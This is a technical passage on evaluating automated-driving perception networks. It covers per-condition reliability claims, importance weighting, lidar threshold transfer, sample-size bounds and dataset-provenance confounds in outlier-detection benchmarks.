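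Supporters reply that each group should have its own score. The 5% and 60% figures stay the same whatever the mix of frames, and a developer who knows how often it snows can weight them accordingly. Adding snowy frames then only makes the 60% figure more precise. With ten independent snowy frames, its 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 7.

Separate scores also make it possible to see differences that are lost in an average. The network in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* had the best segmentation score on WildDash 2's driving scenes and handled common hazards slightly better than its rivals. But its overall score was slightly below the top score because it tended to find roads and cars in the negative frames. A buyer who wants a network for ordinary roads with a separate monitor might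 reasonably choose it over the overall winner.

WildDash calculates an impact for each hazard by comparing the groups of frames labelled none, low and high:

impact = min(score_low, score_high) / max(score_none, score_low) − 1

An impact of −30% means the score falls by 30% of its value. The table compares three networks, and the 2018 and 2022 networks were both trained on the larger Vistas set. The p-values for the 2022 network give the probability of a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect.

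| Hazard | 2018 network, original WildDash | 2022 network, WildDash 2 | p-value, 2022 network | Leaderboard leader, April 2026, WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual road surface | −17% | −47% | 0.0002 | −23% |
| Particles | −3% | −30% | 0.0007 | −22% |
| Windscreen | −12% | −29% | 0.0015 | −39% |
| Underexposure | −34% | −28% | 0.0003 | −24% |
| Blur | −8% | −23% | 0.0028 | −21% |
| Overexposure | −47% | −16% | 0.0060 | −15% |
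| Unusual vehicles or people | −9% | −12% | 0.15 | −13% |
| Own bonnet in view | −32% | −9% | 0.069 | −5% |
| Hidden objects | −5% | −3% | 0.020 | −6% |
| Lens distortion | −15% | 0% | 0.097 | 0% |

Seven of the ten hazards have a p-value below 0.05 for the 2022 network. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, a stricter limit of 0.005 can be used, and five hazards meet it: road surface, particles, windscreen, underexposure and blur. When Zendel and colleagues added WildDash 2 frames to the training data, none of the ten impacts grew and most shrank, so the figures are specific to a particular model and its training.

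The measured effects of hazards also depend heavily on which frames represent each hazard. On the original WildDash, overexposure was the worst hazard and particles hardly mattered. On WildDash 2, particles were among the worst and overexposure had a moderate effect. The change of networks between the two tests is probably not the main reason, because the two networks that Bevandić and colleagues ran on the original WildDash test lost 24% and 35% to overexposure and at most 3% to particles, much like the 2018 network. Zendel and colleagues had noticed that the original particles group mixed fog and heavy rain with light snowfall. The original test also had only 141 driving frames for all ten hazards, and frames with heavy blur scored higher than frames with none.

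Some outlier groups remain small even in a larger dataset. Heavy particles appear in 1.9% of WildDash 2 frames, and at that rate the hidden test would have about a dozen such scenes among its 632 driving scenes. The groups may also differ in other ways. Snow-covered roads are more common in some countries and outside cities, so part of the 47% fall for unusual road surfaces could come from unfamiliar surroundings. Separating the effect of the surface from that of the surroundings would require paired images of the same place.

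Reporting by group can also expose a side effect of a monitor that does not show in the overall average. Bevandić and colleagues compared a network that had a separate output for outliers with one that used low confidence to detect them. The network with the separate output did better on negative frames and scored slightly higher across all driving scenes, 43.8% against 43.3%. But it lost 35% of its score on overexposed frames, while the other network lost 24%, and with lens distortion the losses were 22% and 7%. The network with the separate output tended to mark ordinary roads and cars in such frames as outliers.

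A report that groups frames by hazard covers only the hazards that someone thought of and found frames for. Bevandić and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee every situation, so they want tests to also include content entirely foreign to driving. Published outliers also stop being outliers once developers train on them, as Bevandić and colleagues did with the WildDash validation images. The WildDash organisers keep the annotations of the test frames hidden for this reason, but they would have to keep collecting new frames to keep the test unfamiliar.

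## The case for a separate reliability claim for each driving condition

WildDash scores each hazard separately so that readers can see where a network is weak. Some safety researchers go further and argue that a reliability claim is valid only for the driving condition in which engineers tested it. In their view, a test that drops the snowy frames measures reliability only on dry roads, and a test that pools them with the dry frames measures it only for the mix of conditions in that recording campaign, so neither result holds for driving in general.

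### The mix of conditions

The overall error rate A is the average of the error rates A_c in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Patel and Jung measured a lidar detector on nuScenes and found that false detections made up 9% of its accepted detections in an average clear frame and 17% in an average rainy one. Of their daylight validation frames, 4,449 were clear and 968 (18%) were rainy. The table gives the weighted average for this mix and three others.

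| Mix | Rainy frames | Overall false share |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy frames dropped | 0% | 9.0% |
| A dry region | 2% | 9.2% |
| nuScenes in daylight | 18% | 10.4% |
| A wet season | 50% | 13.0% |

If a safety requirement allowed 10%, the same detector would pass with the first two mixes and fail with the other two. The nuScenes mix depends on where its creators drove and which scenes they picked, so it doesn't indicate what weather a customer's car will meet.

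Even with the correct frequencies, A would not measure danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one.

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so A ≤ max_c A_c. A detector that meets a limit in every condition therefore meets it under any mix of conditions, and nobody has to know how often it rains. This is the main advantage of separate claims, but it depends on two assumptions. The frames within each condition must resemble those in operation, so a test in drizzle does not cover a downpour. Each frame must also belong to only one condition. Weather satisfies this, but distance does not, because one frame can contain both near and far cars.

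### Recall by weather and time of day

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate reliability separately for each situation. They ran the detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K's validation images and counted how many annotated people it found. Each estimate starts from a weak prior worth one person found and one missed:

estimated recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
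|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure is close to the clear-day figure and does not reflect the result in fog. With only 22 people in the foggy group, a 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.10 to 0.44, still well below 0.65. This calculation treats each person as an independent trial, but one foggy image can contain several people. If the 22 people come from only a few images, the true interval is wider.

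Herd and colleagues also weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs and again got 0.653. The results had to match because they took the frequencies from the same dataset. They gave the weighted figure about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate because it included the limited evidence from rare situations. To get an overall recall for a different place, they would need to know how often each situation occurs there.

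Separate estimates also depend on correct condition labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy group, that group's estimated recall rose visibly, because 22 observations are too few to dilute the mistake.

### Reweighting a test set

Developers who know the mix on the road can keep their test set and change how much each frame counts. This is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. Each input x gets a weight equal to its probability density on the road divided by its density in the test set:

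w(x) = p_road(x) / p_test(x)

The error on the road is then estimated from n test frames with losses ℓ as

R = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) · ℓ(x_i)

Suppose a perception system fails on 45 of 900 dry frames and 60 of 100 snowy frames in a test set. The raw error is 10.5%. For roads that are snowy 2% of the time, each dry frame gets a weight of 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 and each snowy frame gets 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The weighted error is then 6.1%. For roads that are snowy half the time, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and the error is 32.5%.

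*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting as generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of the error in the new setting. It also warns that the method can work badly in finite samples when the weights vary widely or have no upper limit. The example shows why. A common measure of how many equally weighted frames a weighted set is worth is

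n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If half the driving is in snow but only 100 of the 1,000 frames are snowy, the frames must be reweighted, and they then estimate reliability about as precisely as 360 frames sampled from that driving. If only 10 were snowy, each of those would need a weight of 50, and the whole set would be equivalent to about 40 frames.

If the test set has no snowy frames, the method cannot work, because the weight for snow is 0.5 divided by zero and there is no frame to apply it to. The formula can still return a plausible number. With 1,000 dry frames, 50 failures and a weight of 0.5 for each frame, it gives an error of 2.5%, because the missing half of the driving adds no failures to the total. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives the dry-road error of 5%. The true error in this example is 32.5%.

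The same survey describes stabilising the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which brings large and small weights closer together. Another method is to cap them. Both reduce noise by moving the result back towards the unweighted score, but neither adds information about a condition that nobody recorded.

For camera images, engineers know neither density and must estimate their ratio from features. Features unrelated to the error make this harder. In a simplified mathematical model, *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds that each irrelevant feature whose distribution shifts by an amount τ multiplies the leading part of the risk by 1 + τ²/3. At τ = 0.9 the factor is 1.27, and ten such features multiply it by about 11. The result concerns training, but the extra variation in the weights would also affect a test. Weighting only by a few conditions,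 such as weather and time of day, avoids this problem but ignores differences within each condition.

### Matching the test set to neuron activations

A car in operation has no annotations, and its maker may not be allowed to store the images. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose a way to adapt a test set without either:

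1. While driving, the system sorts the values of selected neurons into bins and keeps only the counts.
2. Engineers run the original test set through the same network and bin the values in the same way.
3. An optimiser removes as few test items as possible until, for every neuron and bin, the share in the test set is within a tolerance ε of the share in operation.
4. Engineers recompute the safety performance on the items that remain.

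The optimiser has to handle all neurons together, because removing a test item can correct one neuron's histogram but distort another's. In effect, the method gives each item a weight of 0 or 1.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines, and a separate "operational" set of 5,300 images with far fewer of them. They matched the histograms of 20 neurons with ε = 0.01. In most runs, the digit frequencies in the reduced test set moved closer to those in the operational set. The calculation usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop.

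This result is far from being evidence about driving. The experiment changed how often each digit occurred, which is a label shift, although Cheng and colleagues present the method as a remedy for covariate shift. They also compared only the digit frequencies, and did not check whether the method achieved its purpose of making the error rate on the reduced test set match the one in operation.

The method would have further limits on the road. To match driving with half its frames in snow, it would have to remove about 800 dry frames from a set of 900 dry and 100 snowy ones. If the set had no snowy frames, no subset would match when snow produced unusual activations. The histograms could still match if the network responded to snow much as it does to dry streets, but the reduced test would then miss every error that snow causes.

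### A threshold moved to another condition

A lidar detector can meet a performance target by rejecting detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still meets the target in another.

For each of two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a standard lidar design. The ensemble reports a car only if at least three members draw overlapping boxes. Two numbers express the uncertainty of a detection:

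- The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average IoU between the members' boxes, so it rises when they disagree about the position or size of the car.
- The existence indicator is 1 minus the members' average confidence, with zero confidence for a member that found nothing.

A detection is wrong if it does not match an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. Wrong detections include badly placed boxes around real cars as well as boxes where there is no car. The performance target limits the per-frame false share, which is the fraction of accepted detections in each frame that are wrong, averaged over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero.

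Patel and Jung selected thresholds with a procedure called Learn then Test. It tests candidates in order from strictest to loosest, stops at the first one that fails a statistical test, and keeps the one before it. If the recorded units are independent, the selected threshold keeps the false share within the limit with 95% probability, but only for data like those used to select it. They then applied the same threshold to separate data from another condition and computed a 95% interval for the false share in those data. The target is met if the whole interval lies at or below the limit and missed if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

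The study tested transfers in both directions between near and far cars on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Transfers between datasets used one detector's threshold on the other detector, so the sensor, location and network all changed at once. The targets were limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, fixed in advance. Exploratory limits of 5% and 10% were also fixed to see where the test would start to give answers.

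When the count was in frames, no threshold passed the selection at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit. The other three limits gave 240 outcomes over five random divisions of the data, and 168 of those outcomes were decided. The 240 outcomes are not independent, because all five divisions use the same recordings.

At the 1% limit, only moving the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI missed the target in all five divisions. Some moves between distances missed it in one or three divisions, and no move between weather conditions missed it. At the 10% limit, moving a threshold from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain missed the target in at least four of five divisions for at least one indicator. The reverse moves always met it.

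Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the condition itself typically kept no more than 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the loss. Some thresholds rejected nearly every detection. A threshold that accepts detections in only 5 of 1,000 frames meets the limit even if every accepted detection is wrong, because its average false share cannot exceed 0.5%.

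The 29% also excludes cars that the ensemble never detected. On nuScenes, its detections matched only 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with about 12% of all annotated cars. This weak performance is partly due to training the nuScenes networks for about half the usual time. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs a second target for missed objects, because a stricter threshold reduces false detections but misses more real cars.

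### Rain, AUROC and the false share

The next table shows how the detections changed in four transfers that exceeded a limit, counted in frames.

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
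| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the per-frame false share at the transferred threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Both can rise because AUROC is calculated from pairs of one wrong and one correct detection, so it does not depend on how many of each there are.

Suppose the threshold accepts 72% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in both clear weather and rain. Of 1,000 detections in clear weather, 330 are wrong. The threshold accepts 66 of these and 482 correct ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 420 of 1,000 are wrong. The threshold accepts 84 of these and 418 correct ones, so 17% of the accepted detections are wrong. These match the shares that Patel and Jung measured over all accepted detections together. The shares differ even though, in this example, the indicator separates correct from wrong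 detections equally well in both kinds of weather.

The per-frame share rose more steeply because it also depends on which frames contain the errors. For example, one frame might have ten accepted detections and another two, with two of the twelve wrong. If both errors are in the fuller frame, the per-frame shares are 20% and 0%, and their average is 10%. If each frame has one error, the shares are 10% and 50%, and the average is 30%. In rain, there were more wrong detections, and they were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the per-frame share further.

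The threshold transferred poorly from nuScenes to KITTI for a different reason. The spatial indicator was generally lower on KITTI, with a median of 0.12 for correct detections, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. A threshold suited to nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the indicator's AUROC was much better on KITTI. A falling AUROC gave warning of a problem only for distance.

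The rain result is tentative. It comes from 24 scenes whose descriptions contain the word "rain", which may mean falling rain or just a wet road. These scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change.

### Frames from the same recording

Frames half a second apart in nuScenes show the same cars from almost the same position, so a detector that misplaces a box in one frame will probably misplace it in the next. Every outcome decided so far was reached by counting each frame as independent evidence.

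Survey statisticians estimate the effect of such dependence with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each recorded sequence and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If ρ is 0.1, these frames are worth about 1,200 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, about 300. Patel and Jung did not estimate ρ. They note that the independent evidence could even amount to fewer than 150 units, because some scenes come from the same drive and share its vehicle, day and weather.

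They therefore repeated the analysis with one value per recorded sequence, the average false share over its frames. This decided only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all on nuScenes, and in each case a 10% limit was met. The analysis could not show that any transfer missed its target.

Another run divided the data by whole sequences but still counted individual frames. Every transfer that had missed its target in at least four of five divisions did so again, so near-duplicate frames in both parts do not explain those results. The rises in the false share may well be real, but 150 scenes are too few to establish them at the stated error probability.

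### The number of recordings a limit requires

Engineers can work out the minimum amount of evidence before recording anything. Suppose the true false share is just above the limit α. In the case most favourable to the detector, each independent unit is either free of false detections or entirely wrong, and the chance of seeing n clean units in a row is about (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule this out at an error probability δ′, engineers need

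n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung allow an error probability of 5% for selecting a threshold and 2.5% for testing it. With a 1% limit, the selection requires 299 units (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up) and the test requires 368 different units.

| Limit | Units to select a threshold | Units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

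nuScenes provided 68 scenes for selection and 67 for testing. Even if all 67 had been free of false detections, they could not have shown that any limit below about 5.4% was met. There were only 9 to 12 rain scenes in each part, and 12 clean scenes cannot support a limit below about 26%.

These are minimum numbers, and any false detection raises them. If each unit is either right or wrong, one wrong unit raises the number needed to test a 1% limit from 368 to about 555. Making several claims at once also raises the required number. If a safety case relies on ten conditions and divides the error probability equally among them, each test needs 597 clean units.

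The total can still become very large, because conditions combine and each combination needs its own recordings. Rain or no rain, day or night, and high or low wind already make eight combinations. At a 1% limit, selecting and testing a threshold for each would take more than 5,300 independent sequences in total. At 20 seconds each, that is only about 30 hours of recording, so the main difficulty is finding thousands of separate drives in the right conditions.

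Developers can give rare conditions a larger share of the dataset than they have in real driving, since a separate score for each condition does not depend on the mix of conditions. They can also use one threshold for several conditions if it meets the target in each. A separate threshold for rain requires the car to detect rain, and errors in detecting it count against the same target.

### Whether more images would help

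Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that no number of images would be enough, as their subtitle, "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", suggests. They start from a formula for the expected squared difference between a model's accuracy on n test images and its accuracy on all N images it could ever meet:

MSE = E[ρ²] · ((N − 1)/n) · (1 − n/N) · σ²

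Here ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right, and σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy from image to image, which is at most 1/4. If collectors tend to pick easy images, ρ is positive. Nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone, and without a limit on ρ the formula gives no useful bound on the error.

They then suppose that a test set contains half of all possible images and that ρ² is 0.01 (ρ is about 0.1). The expected squared error is σ²/100, the same as for a random sample of 100 images, and the accuracy estimate can be off by 5 percentage points. They conclude that developers need to test at least half of all possible images to be confident of coming within 5 points. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, they would need to test 5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

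This last step does not follow. In the same paper, Goldman and Tsotsos give an upper limit on ρ², which for small samples is n/(N − n). For a million images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible for any real dataset. The correlation shrinks with the fraction sampled, and the size of the population has little effect on the error. A truly random sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of about one percentage point however large N is.

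Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples work. They give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray for a year. Those X-rays can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its images change little. A fleet that saves frames at random moments would be in a similar position for its own roads, cameras and season. Such a sample is easier to collect than a random sample of all the photographs in the world, but it would still include few frames from rare conditions.

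Their stronger argument is that collecting more data with a biased process does not remove the bias. A million frames from a crew that stays home in heavy rain contain no more information about heavy rain than a thousand do. They cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of 10.

Statisticians call a test set with a fixed number of frames per condition a quota sample. It is reliable only if the selection within each condition is close to random. If a crew records rain only in light traffic, neither a separate rain score nor a larger weight for rain will correct for the missing frames of rain in heavier traffic. Weighting by group, which Goldman and Tsotsos discuss as post-stratification, also requires known group sizes and a non-zero chance of recording every kind of image. Weather records could supply some of the group sizes for driving, but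 no comparable records exist for unusual objects on the road.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model makes its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This could show that a detector relies on the wrong cue, but it would not give a failure rate to compare with a limit. Engineers still need a sample, collected as randomly as possible within each condition, to estimate that rate.

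### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

The two documents support separate evidence for each condition but do not specify how much is needed. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate triggering conditions such as rain, although its statistical example covers only one environment. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and they must monitor vehicles in the field to check their estimates and find new risks. Tests of listed conditions cannot establish the risk from unknown scenarios, because the bound A ≤ max_c A_c covers only the conditions on the list.

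The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It asks developers for a project-specific assurance argument. According to Patel and Jung, the document also lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence, and notes that estimating an error rate takes a certain number of samples. A developer who reports 2,000 rainy frames from ten drives should therefore report the number of drives as well.

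Patel and Jung propose a response to each possible result. If a detector misses its target in rain, developers can choose another threshold for rain, exclude rain from the operational design domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle. If the result is inconclusive, they should record more independent sequences and treat rain as unverified until then. If the detector meets the target, they can use the threshold in rain, provided that enough detections of real cars still reach the planner.

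## Do outlier scores detect novelty or only a change of dataset?

Developers who want to reject snowy frames or test them separately need an outlier score that can find them. To check such a score, researchers usually take ordinary frames from one dataset and outliers from another, then measure how well the score separates the two groups. Nobody has to label individual frames, since the dataset a frame comes from alone determines whether it counts as an outlier.

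However, two datasets also differ in their cameras, resolution, colour grading and locations, and a score that responds to any of these differences will pass the test. Cityscapes images, for example, are 2,048 pixels wide. A program that checked only image width would separate Cityscapes from any dataset of a different width with an AUROC of 1, but it could not detect unusual objects, such as a sofa on the road.

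Some of the best results for frame-level scores come from tests that compare frames from different datasets. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' scores separated Cityscapes from A2D2 almost perfectly, but the difference in cameras alone could explain this. The same scores did less well on synthetic fog, where both groups of frames came from the same cameras, although that could also be because thin fog is hard to detect.

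### A V-JEPA novelty score on two benchmarks

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, measured how much provenance can inflate a result. They wanted to automate clip triage, which means ranking recorded clips so that human reviewers see the important ones first, such as reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. Their score uses V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that turns footage into vectors. It works in three steps:

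1. The frozen model turns each pair of consecutive frames into a vector of 1,024 numbers, once from the full images and once with half of the image patches blanked out.
2. A small network, trained only on unlabelled nuScenes clips, predicts the vector of the full images from that of the masked ones.
3. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and the true vector, averaged over the clip.

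The score is based on the idea that unfamiliar content should be harder to predict. In the first test, 32 clips worth reviewing came from Waymo (13), BDD100K (9) and nuScenes (10), while 32 routine clips all came from nuScenes. The score reached an average precision (AP) of 0.89, where chance was 0.50. The second test used the same trained network on 83 clips, all from nuScenes, of which 20 were worth reviewing. AP was 0.29, where chance was 0.24.

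The novelty score also separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965. A simple classifier trained on the V-JEPA vectors to recognise the dataset reached 1.00. Separating the datasets is enough to explain the first result, because a score that ranked the 22 outside clips first and ordered the nuScenes clips at random would have an average AP of about 0.90.

Training seems to have created this sensitivity to which dataset a clip came from. A score that measures only how much the masking changes a clip's vector, without a trained network, had an AUROC of 0.45 for separating the datasets. Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that the network reduced its error most reliably by predicting what all nuScenes clips have in common, rather than the rare details that make a clip worth reviewing, but they did not test this directly. Within nuScenes, training did not help. A network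 trained on five times as much footage had an AP of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for a network with random weights.

They also trained a supervised probe, a logistic regression on the same V-JEPA vectors, using 437 labelled nuScenes clips from scenes not used in the test. The next table compares the probe with the novelty score and a nearest-neighbour score on the 83 test clips.

| Score | AP | AUROC | Clips worth reviewing in the top ten |
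|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| V-JEPA novelty | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.30 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Supervised probe | 0.50 | 0.66 | 6 |

Pavuluri and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain the information a reviewer needs but that the novelty score does not extract it. The AP figures support this, but by AUROC the probe is only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour score. Its main advantage is at the top of the list, where it found six useful clips instead of two. With only 20 positives, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.15, even if the clips are independent.

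The evidence that provenance inflated the first result is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much supervision helps. Both kinds of evidence come from one video model and one masking method, and only two people labelled the clips. Averaging each clip into a single vector may also have hidden small or brief events. A clip can also be worth reviewing without being novel. For example, an ordinary car running a red light may look entirely familiar. The low AP therefore shows that the score failed at triage, but the score might still detect some kinds of novelty within nuScenes.

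### KITTI and nuScenes objects against ImageNet

Older work has the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on objects cropped from driving images. The KITTI version had four classes (cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians) and the nuScenes version had ten. For outliers, they used the whole ImageNet test set, a collection of general photographs.

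Their method generates artificial outliers during training, then compares a new object's output vector with the average vector of its predicted class. With known objects as the positives, it had an AP of 0.90 on KITTI and 0.92 on nuScenes, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for softmax confidence from the same networks. The method therefore separates cropped road users from ImageNet pictures better than softmax does, but the reason is unclear, because a crop from a car's camera probably differs from an ordinary photograph in sharpness, lighting and framing, whatever it contains.

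The ImageNet pictures may also include cars. Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge this, but they couldn't easily remove those pictures because ImageNet does not publish labels for its test set. They argue that the overlap is small and the same for every method. But it affects methods differently, because one that correctly recognises a car in an ImageNet picture loses points, while one that rejects every ImageNet picture does not. When outliers were the positive class, their method scored below softmax on both datasets, and they suggest that overlapping classes may be the reason on KITTI.

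They also showed results for three road users from outside nuScenes. Their method accepted an ordinary car and rejected a beer bike (a bar on wheels that its passengers pedal) and a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna. This is some evidence that the score doesn't depend only on the dataset, since it would then have rejected the car too. Three selected pictures are too few to settle the question, but a larger set of such pictures would make a much better test than ImageNet.

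### Boxes that contain no object

Object detection researchers mostly use a benchmark introduced with VOS, the method that trains on artificial feature vectors. In its driving version, the known objects come from BDD100K and the unfamiliar ones from two general photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. A detection counts as known if its image comes from BDD100K and as unfamiliar otherwise.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested whether an outlier score depends on the object or on the image around it. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size in a part of the image with no detected objects and computed the outlier score for this background box. A score that depends only on objects should not separate background boxes in BDD100K from those in the other collections, so its AUROC should be 0.5.

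Each table cell gives the result with MS-COCO as the source of outliers, then with OpenImages. PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method, a Mahalanobis distance computed from features inside the box.

| Score | AUROC on detected objects | Distance of AUROC from 0.5 on background boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Energy | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.14 / 0.27 |
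| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
| SAFE | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| PLUM | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.04 / 0.06 |

SAFE, which uses the detector layers most sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, was about as far from chance on background boxes as on detected objects. Its high benchmark score is therefore little evidence that it detects unfamiliar objects. The nearest-neighbour score and PLUM also did well on objects but were close to chance on the background, so differences between the source datasets do not explain every good result on this benchmark.

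The check has a weakness, because a box that overlaps no detection may still contain an object the detector missed. A kitchen also looks different from a street, so a score that responds to the background of a kitchen photograph may be detecting a real difference in the scene. But that difference doesn't show whether the object in the detected box is unfamiliar.

Lee and colleagues ran a second check with PASCAL-VOC, another general photo collection, in place of BDD100K. They took the known objects from MS-COCO, like the unfamiliar ones, instead of from PASCAL-VOC. SAFE's AUROC fell by 0.28, and no other score changed by more than 0.04. They also report that in a similar comparison by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025), VOS lost most of its advantage once known and unfamiliar objects both came from MS-COCO.

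The framing of a photograph can reveal which dataset it came from. With a second detector, 2.7% of the boxes in BDD100K touched the edge of the image, compared with 32% in MS-COCO and 34% in OpenImages. A score based only on whether a box touched the edge would have an AUROC of about 0.65. PLUM removes this cue by ranking each box only among known boxes of similar size with the same edge contact. With this detector, the ranking lowered the average AUROC on BDD100K from 0.96 to 0.94, because edge contact had counted as evidence of novelty in the unranked distance.

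### Known classes among the outliers

Another fault in the OpenImages part of this benchmark is that some images contain classes that the detector was trained on, though none should. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, searched its 1,852 images with a detector that recognises over 500 classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 images (5.6%). These objects made up about 14% of the BDD100K detector's detections in the OpenImages set and about 13% of the PASCAL-VOC detector's. The counts are estimates because the search relied on a detector.

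Known objects in the outlier images inflate FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar objects accepted as known. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes in these images, and 138 of them are correctly detected cars. The monitor correctly accepts 95% of the cars and wrongly accepts half of the other 862 objects. The benchmark counts all 562 accepted boxes as errors and reports an FPR95 of 56%, although the monitor accepted only 50% of the unfamiliar objects. When He and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the measured FPR95 fell by 5.6 percentage points for BDD100K and by 9.9 points for PASCAL-VOC.

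The ordinary images are contaminated too, since about 17% of the 10,000 BDD100K test images contained at least one unlabeled, unfamiliar object. This can make the alarm threshold looser than intended, so that more unfamiliar objects pass. A 95% threshold permits 50 rejections per 1,000 detections in ordinary images. If 20 of those detections are really unfamiliar objects with very high outlier scores, they account for 20 of the rejections, leaving only 30 for ordinary objects.

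Contamination makes a monitor look worse than it is, while provenance can make it look better. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because provenance helps some scores far more than others.

He and colleagues built two cleaner test sets of 1,000 images each. Near-OoD has objects similar to the known classes, and Far-OoD has clearly different objects or none. They discarded any image in which a detector found a known class. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) likewise separates near, far and "farther" outliers, and according to Lee and colleagues it also removes the overlap between known and unfamiliar classes. Neither step removes a provenance effect unless the two groups also come from the same source, and the Near-OoD and Far-OoD images still come from OpenImages.

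This makes one of He and colleagues' own results hard to interpret. They trained a BDD100K detector to treat about 2,000 pictures from Caltech 256, another general photo collection, as background. The detector then drew 133 boxes on Near-OoD, down from 701. It may have learned to ignore unfamiliar objects, or to draw fewer boxes in pictures that don't look like driving footage. The test can't distinguish the two, because all the known objects came from BDD100K and all the unfamiliar ones from photo collections.

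### When a change of dataset is worth detecting

Supporters of cross-dataset tests can argue that a new camera or city is a real shift, which a vehicle should notice. Pavuluri and colleagues justified their first test on the grounds that new footage from a fleet may come from different vehicles, cameras, cities and weather than the training data, so a test with other datasets resembles actual use.

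An outlier score that detects only a change of dataset can still help decide whether earlier test results apply. The three Cityscapes networks that Henriksson and colleagues tested did much worse on BDD100K, so a monitor that flagged every BDD100K frame would have given a useful warning, whether it responded to the camera or to the streets. But the flag would only be a reason to test the networks again, because a model can work well on a new dataset, as the Cityscapes network did on KITTI in 2016.

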